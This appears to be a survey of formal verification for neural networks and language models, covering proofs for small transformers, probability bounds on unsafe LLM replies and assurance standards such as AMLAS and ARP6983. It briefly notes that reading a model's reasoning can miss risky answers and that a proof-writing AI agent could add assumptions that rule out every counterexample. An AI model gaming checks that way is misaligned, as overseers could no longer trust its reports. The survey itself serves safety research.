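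Even the best figures overstate the protection. The shares of variants inside the boxes count all boxes, including those for which the verifier found no proof, and it found proofs for only 11.7% of the reworded boxes for robot questions. The researchers also generated the test variants with many of the same operations they used to build the boxes, whereas real users will phrase things in ways that no program generated.

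A box can also contain sentences with the wrong meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase a question about whether the user was talking to a human, and it produced a question about whether someone enjoys conversation. If the embedding of that sentence falls inside a proved box, the filter is guaranteed to misclassify it, even though the proof is correct, because the embedding places sentences with different meanings in the same box.

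### Proofs about small transformers

Researchers can prove properties of a complete transformer if it is small and they know how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used it in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 transformers. Each model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has one attention layer and no other processing layers.

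There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, so a computer can try them all. Longer inputs would soon make this impossible. The researchers found that the models give larger numbers more attention, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and copy the number that gets the most.

This structure lets the proof check simpler inputs in place of the original ones. For the input 5, 20, 60, 33, it checks inputs that end in 33, have 60 as their largest number and contain at most one other number, either 5 or 20. If the model is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original. Many original inputs share the same simpler ones, so the proof avoids most of the checking.

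| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best of the shorter proofs | 2 million | 70.2% |

These are lower limits on average accuracy, whereas most properties in this field must hold for every input. A limit of 95.3% still allows the model to be wrong on nearly 800,000 inputs. The number of combinations the second proof must check also grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens instead of 64 numbers would produce about 125 trillion combinations, even for this simple task.

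The shorter proofs avoid the cube by replacing parts of the model with simpler approximations. Each approximation has a small error, and the proof must assume that these errors combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues approximated three matrices separately, the assumed error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the resulting limit useless. Interval arithmetic has the same weakness. A large language model has dozens of layers in which such errors could build up, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they don't.

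So far the method has been more useful for judging explanations of models than for making models safe. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how a better explanation leads to a shorter proof and a tighter limit.

#### Proving that a circuit matches the model

Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of a network that they believe produces a certain behaviour. They usually test it by fixing the rest of the network at constant values and checking whether the circuit still gives the same outputs on some examples. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input. They then use α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a set amount for every input near the examples. Engineers also double a network in this way to check monotonicity.

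A small circuit is easier to understand, so the search removes one component at a time and keeps each removal if the proof still works. Even when no single component can be removed, removing two together may still leave a valid circuit. The thorough version of the search can need a number of proofs proportional to the square of the number of components, which would be a very large number for a language model.

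Hadad and colleagues tested the method on image networks. Circuits found by sampling stopped matching the full network after tiny changes to the input, while theirs provably matched it throughout the chosen sets. This makes the explanation of a model more reliable, but a faithful circuit still reproduces the model's bad behavior.

### Bounding what a language model may write

Researchers can bound the probability that a full-size language model's reply to a single prompt passes a test. BEAVER, a tool by Wadhwa and colleagues, computes such bounds with a method like branch and bound. It builds a tree of partial replies and always extends the most probable unfinished one. A separate program checks whether each completed reply is acceptable.

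Suppose the search has so far found acceptable replies with a total probability of 55% and unacceptable ones with a total of 15%. The other 30% belongs to replies that are still unfinished. The probability of an acceptable reply is therefore between 55% and 85%. These limits hold whenever the search stops, and more computing time brings them closer together.

Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt "risky" if the probability of an acceptable reply is below 90%, and "safe" otherwise. The example prompt is certainly risky, even though almost a third of the probability is unexplored. They used 300 prompts per task, built from instructions designed to provoke bad replies. The table shows three of their five models.

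| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided | Toxic text: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. A simpler method, which draws random replies and adds up their probabilities, certified far fewer prompts as risky for toxic text because it kept drawing the same replies.

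The results are much more useful for exposing bad models than for confirming that a model is good. A "safe" prompt may still produce an unacceptable reply one time in ten. The replies were at most 32 tokens long, and the search gets harder as they get longer. Text counts as toxic if the Detoxify classifier scores it at least 0.5, so the limits depend on how reliable that classifier is, and a reply that politely gives dangerous medical advice could pass.

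Monitoring a model by reading its reasoning can miss risky answers. Two models wrote out their reasoning, including draft code, before answering. When the draft passed the security test, the answer was still certified as risky 22% of the time for one model and 49% for the other.

#### When the requirement is precise

The method works better when the requirement has an exact form. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, checked a small language model that plans how to manufacture a part. There are only 7,840 possible part descriptions. The requirement is that each plan must start with one operation that gives the part its shape, followed by any refining operations and then any finishing operations.

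Their program ignores every next step with a probability below 0.5% and adds up the ignored probability. The true probability of a correct plan is at least the total for the correct plans it found, and at most that total plus the ignored probability. A version of the model trained on 15% of the data got every test case right when it always chose the most probable next step. But on average, 9.3% of its probability lay in branches the program ignored, and a system that picks steps at random would sometimes follow them. With 30% of the data, the model had at least a 90% chance of a correctly ordered plan for 97.1% of the test parts, and with 50% it did for all of them.

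For versions trained on at least 10% of the data, the program found no plan in the wrong order. Spieker and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove there are none, because the branches the program ignored may contain some.

They also checked a model with 87 million parameters that writes chemical formulas as text, using standard chemistry software to judge its output. For 110 of 200 prompts, they found no valid molecule among the replies. The prompts were fragments of one or two atoms, so the result is weak evidence about normal use, but it shows that the content of well-formed text can be far from correct.

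### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs to cover far more than this. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose an approach that needs three things: a model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that model. The cruise control proved safe using VerSAILLE has all three on a small scale. Its model of the world is a few equations for the motion of two cars, and its specification is that they never collide.

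Critics doubt that anyone can build the first part for the systems that matter most. Biology and chemistry have no complete rules from which a prover could start, and even with such rules, nobody could measure the state of the world precisely enough to derive strong guarantees. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that one group of proposals would need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because scientists don't know what much of human genetic material is.

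Supporters reply that the slow spread of formal methods so far is a poor guide to their future. They expect attackers to become much more powerful and AI systems to become much better at mathematics, which would make proofs more necessary and easier to get. They also propose replacing the large network with a program that can be verified. The speaker in *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated procedure analyzed it and produced an ordinary program that does the same, and the researchers then proved in the verification language Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly. The speaker calls this a toy example but wants the law to ban artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, much as it bans the sale of drugs without them.

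Both sides favour using AI to write verified software, but the critic doesn't accept this as a substitute for other work on AI safety, partly because developers who gave up generally capable AI for verified software would fall behind their competitors. The addition example supports the critic's position. Its proof applies to the extracted program, so engineers have to install that program instead of the network, and they can do this only for tasks that an ordinary program can perform. Addition also has an exact definition, which "harmful advice" lacks.

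Two earlier examples give the critics some support. The small drone's safety proof failed when turn rates varied slightly, and the simulated car didn't move as its shield's model predicted. A model of what people do with advice would be far less accurate than the drone and car models. But these examples don't count against proofs for components with a few measurable inputs, where engineers can test the model of the world and add a margin for its errors.

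#### When AI agents write the proofs

AI agents now write very large machine-checked proofs, which removes part of the difficulty. A small, trusted program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the agent or read the whole proof. Agents help most where a proof needs ideas. Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies for one toy task, and VerSAILLE can check a network only after someone has proved a control envelope. Agents could do much of this work, and could also write verified programs to replace some networks.

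Agents help less where the difficulty is computation. Verifiers already search for proofs without human help, and the problem is NP-complete however clever the agent is. If the errors in a large model have no short explanation, there may be no short proof for an agent to find.

A proof checker also accepts any valid proof, but it can't check whether the statement is worth proving or its assumptions are reasonable. An agent that fails to prove a property could succeed by adding an assumption that rules out every counterexample. Authors had good reason to think hard about what to prove when a proof took months, but people may not even read the statements carefully when agents can produce hundreds of proofs in a day.

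## What assurance guidance asks for when a requirement fails

After a model fails a requirement, its developers still have to convince someone else, usually a customer, an assessor or a regulator, that the system is safe. Several organisations have written guidance for this. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers failures in the most detail. EASA has published "concept papers" on AI and is now working on rules. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, are preparing a joint standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). ISO and IEC publish international standards for all industries.

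| Guidance | Issued by | State in late 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | University of York | version 1, February 2021 | no |
| Concept papers on AI | EASA | Issue 02 published in 2024, consultation on Issue 03 closed in August 2026 | only where EASA applies them to a particular project |
| NPA 2025-07, proposed rules on AI | EASA | comments closed, EASA's responses pending | not yet |
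| ARP6983 / ED-324 | SAE International and EUROCAE | draft, due on 31 December 2026 | no |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | ISO and IEC | published in 2023 | no |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | ISO and IEC | second final draft, February 2026 | no |

A company may still have to follow a voluntary document if a contract or a regulator demands it.

### AMLAS

AMLAS is a method for building a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Its six stages cover the machine learning component's role in the system, its safety requirements, the data, training, verification and deployment. AMLAS is meant mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) does not primarily address large language models.

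Every safety requirement needs at least one verification activity, which can be a test or a formal proof. Engineers who choose a proof must document why the property they prove sufficiently represents the requirement. For property 3 of ACAS Xu, they would have to explain why it leaves out an intruder 2,000 feet ahead.

Verification must also be independent of development, with greater independence for more critical models. The verification data might come from different hospitals than the training data, or a separate team or organisation might do the verifying. Developers must not see the verification data, because they could then fix the model for those samples without improving it in general.

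This makes repair awkward because if the verifying team hands over a failed test image for retraining, it can't use that image as an independent test again, so every failed round uses up test data. A proof, however, remains valid even if the developers have seen all the earlier counterexamples.

#### Where a failure sends the work

When a requirement fails, engineers may have to go back to training, to the data or to the requirements themselves, depending on what they find. The separate York guidance by Ashmore and colleagues mentions only data and training. It also asks for enough information about each violation for engineers to fix the cause. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, a network that predicts a vehicle's stopping distance is safe at all tested combinations of temperature, humidity and rain or snow except three. The engineers may need more data around those three points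 to find out exactly which conditions are unsafe.

If engineers change a requirement, they have to validate the new version against the safety requirements that the system places on the component. They can ask experts to review it or simulate a system that obeys it. A simulation would expose a flawed requirement such as the robot's general speed limit. This validation has the same purpose as the logical test for a revision.

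The safety case has to show that the model meets every one of its safety requirements, so engineers can't simply list one as failed and add a backup. They have to go back to the first stage and divide the work between the components again. Hawkins and colleagues allow weaker demands on the model if a component without machine learning provides a backup. A human can also be the backup, but engineers then have to consider that people tend to trust automated systems too much.

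#### Errors that remain

A model that meets its requirements will still make some errors. Engineers must predict these errors from what they learned in testing and verification, and record them in an "erroneous behaviour log". They must then design the system to stay acceptably safe when the predicted errors occur, which requires a way to detect the errors and a safe response to them.

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car whose pedestrian detector has to be 80% accurate but can't achieve that on every frame. The car takes a majority vote over several consecutive frames. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame out of five. If the misses were independent, the majority would be wrong 10.4% of the time with three frames and 5.8% with five. Misses are rarely independent, so the real error rate is probably closer to 20%. Even 5.8% would be far too high for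 a car with no other way of detecting people. The example sets no target for the error rate after voting, so it shows the principle but not when a vote is good enough.

The log also covers only errors that someone has predicted, and engineers have to justify that they have identified enough of them. A verifier can do more than tests here because, for a network with few inputs, it can list every region where it found no proof, as in the hybrid ACAS Xu design.

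### Aviation

EASA already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular design, though its concept papers don't bind the whole industry. In November 2025 it proposed general rules on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

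In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA says it expects evidence in proportion to the risk. Developers should link verification results to the aircraft's safety assessment, keep track of versions and monitor the system in use. The paper contains no procedure for a failed requirement, but it suggests questions for regulators to ask, such as whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and how the operator will detect unexpected behaviour. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* notes that regulators have issued no guidelines on which tools and methods to use to meet EASA's objectives. Manufacturers therefore have to propose their own way of handling a counterexample. EASA's ForMuLA study with Collins was one trial of such methods.

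EASA also suggests that an AI-based tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. When an AI agent writes a proof, a separate proof checker could verify the proof in this way, but not the choice of what to prove.

#### The standard in preparation

In ordinary aircraft software, engineers can trace source code back to the requirements it serves. The committee behind ARP6983/ED-324 points out that engineers can't do this for the inner workings of a trained model. When a model fails a requirement, they therefore can't trace the failure to a faulty line of code.

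The committee's August 2025 draft limits the danger by excluding the most critical aircraft functions, which need assurance level A or B. Engineers must assess how serious a failure would be before they use the standard. The draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and don't change in use. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning, the method behind Boeing's collision-avoidance network, in a second edition.

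According to SAE International and EUROCAE, a deployed model is software and is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". But a qualified model may come with open problem reports, which in aviation software record known problems that the developers have not fixed by the time of approval. A known violation would therefore not always block approval. When their committee presented its draft guidance to the US Federal Aviation Administration, it gave no criterion for deciding which violations may stay open.

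The first ballot at SAE drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December and still lists the document as a draft.

### International standards

ISO/IEC 24029-2 is about using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. A system that fails a robustness check may still be safe, as the harmless violations in the small-drone networks showed.

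ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 will cover formal methods, simulation and other ways of evaluating AI systems. ISO/IEC (2025) put a final draft to a vote from July to September 2025, but the draft went back to the committee in October. ISO/IEC (2026) registered a second final draft in February, which is still the most recent version that the American standards institute ANSI lists.

The July 2025 draft includes a procedure for models that fail a robustness check. Engineers analyze the counterexamples to find out whether the model is too sensitive to one input or has picked up a bias in training. They then check separately whether the model meets its safety specification. This order makes sense because it distinguishes a robustness failure from a safety failure.

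The draft's advice on undecided properties is riskier. If a solver can neither prove nor refute a property, ISO/IEC think the condition given to the solver is probably too weak and recommend strengthening it. Often, though, the solver has run out of time. Engineers can strengthen the condition on the inputs, the outputs, or both, and these choices have very different consequences.

A stronger condition on the inputs allows fewer of them. In the pipe example, limiting x₂ to 0.75 could turn an "unknown" into "proved", but whether the requirement holds for the excluded inputs would still be unknown. Engineers who follow the advice may narrow the requirement without noticing they have revised it.

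A stronger condition on the output, such as y ≤ 1, is safer. A proof of the stricter limit also proves the original one, but a counterexample with y = 1.2 wouldn't show whether the original limit of 1.5 holds. The draft also suggests giving the solver extra facts about the network, such as which ReLUs are always inactive. If those facts are true for all the inputs in question, they help the solver without changing the requirement, so engineers should try this first.

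### Records, approval and open questions

Under both AMLAS and the aviation guidance, developers should record problems and connect the evidence about the model to the safety of the whole system. The records are the verification results and the erroneous behaviour log in AMLAS, and open problem reports in ARP6983/ED-324.

Records matter most when engineers revise a requirement, because without them someone reading the safety case years later would see only a requirement that the model meets. A useful record would include the old requirement, the counterexample, the reason for the change, the evidence that the system is still safe and the model version the change applies to. If another team later removes the component that made the weaker requirement acceptable, they can see from the record that they have to reopen the safety case.

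#### How much may fail

None of this guidance gives a general figure for how large a violated region may be. Hawkins and colleagues leave this to the risk limits for the whole system, which engineers can take from existing systems, standards or the views of experts and users. This is reasonable because the acceptable size depends heavily on the consequences of a failure. The aircraft that relies on its network once every 1,000 hours could tolerate one catastrophic failure in a million uses, but one in a hundred if the failure were less serious and the limit were 10⁻⁵ per hour.

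Paterson and colleagues discuss a stop-sign detector that should cope with fog at least as well as a highly competent human driver. In their illustration, the detector meets its requirement until simulated fog reaches a level of 0.5. They would accept this if the fog expected in normal operation stays below that level. But someone has to convert that level into metres of visibility, and a car will sooner or later meet thicker fog than normal. The car then has to recognise the fog and slow down, stop or hand over to a driver.

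#### Who may approve a revision

Hawkins and colleagues require independence for verification but do not explicitly require it for validating requirements. For validation, they suggest a review by domain experts without specifying who appoints them or whether they may belong to the development team. A team whose model has failed could therefore weaken the requirement and choose who reviews the change. In aviation, the authority must still approve the finished product, but EASA leaves each authority to work out what it can review directly and what may need independent assessment. A simple safeguard would be to have the people responsible for the hazard analysis approve every revision, since they know what the original requirement was meant to prevent.

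#### When "unknown" counts as a failure

If tests can't settle whether the model meets a requirement, Hawkins and colleagues suggest collecting more verification data. They give no equivalent rule for a proof that a verifier can't complete. Either tests or a proof can be enough, so a team could drop the unfinished proof and rely on tests if it justifies that choice. That may be acceptable for a requirement that allows occasional errors. For a requirement that must hold for every input, tests can't replace the missing proof, so a verifier's "unknown" result should count as a failure until someone resolves it. Systems with a fallback can apply this rule automatically by using the fallback for every input without a proof.

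### Does following the guidance make systems safer?

The guidance documents can't establish whether following them reduces accidents. Hawkins and colleagues announced in 2021 that they would validate AMLAS through case studies, and Paterson and colleagues report that developers have since applied it in healthcare, the car industry and aerospace. Such applications can show that engineers are able to follow the method and that it reveals problems, but they don't show that the resulting systems have fewer accidents.

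A direct test of the guidance would compare accident rates in systems built with and without it, but accidents are rare. Suppose there is one accident per 100,000 hours of operation, and following the guidance halves that rate. A study would need nearly 5 million hours from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even a study that large might not show that the guidance caused the difference, because companies that choose to follow voluntary guidance are probably more careful in other ways.
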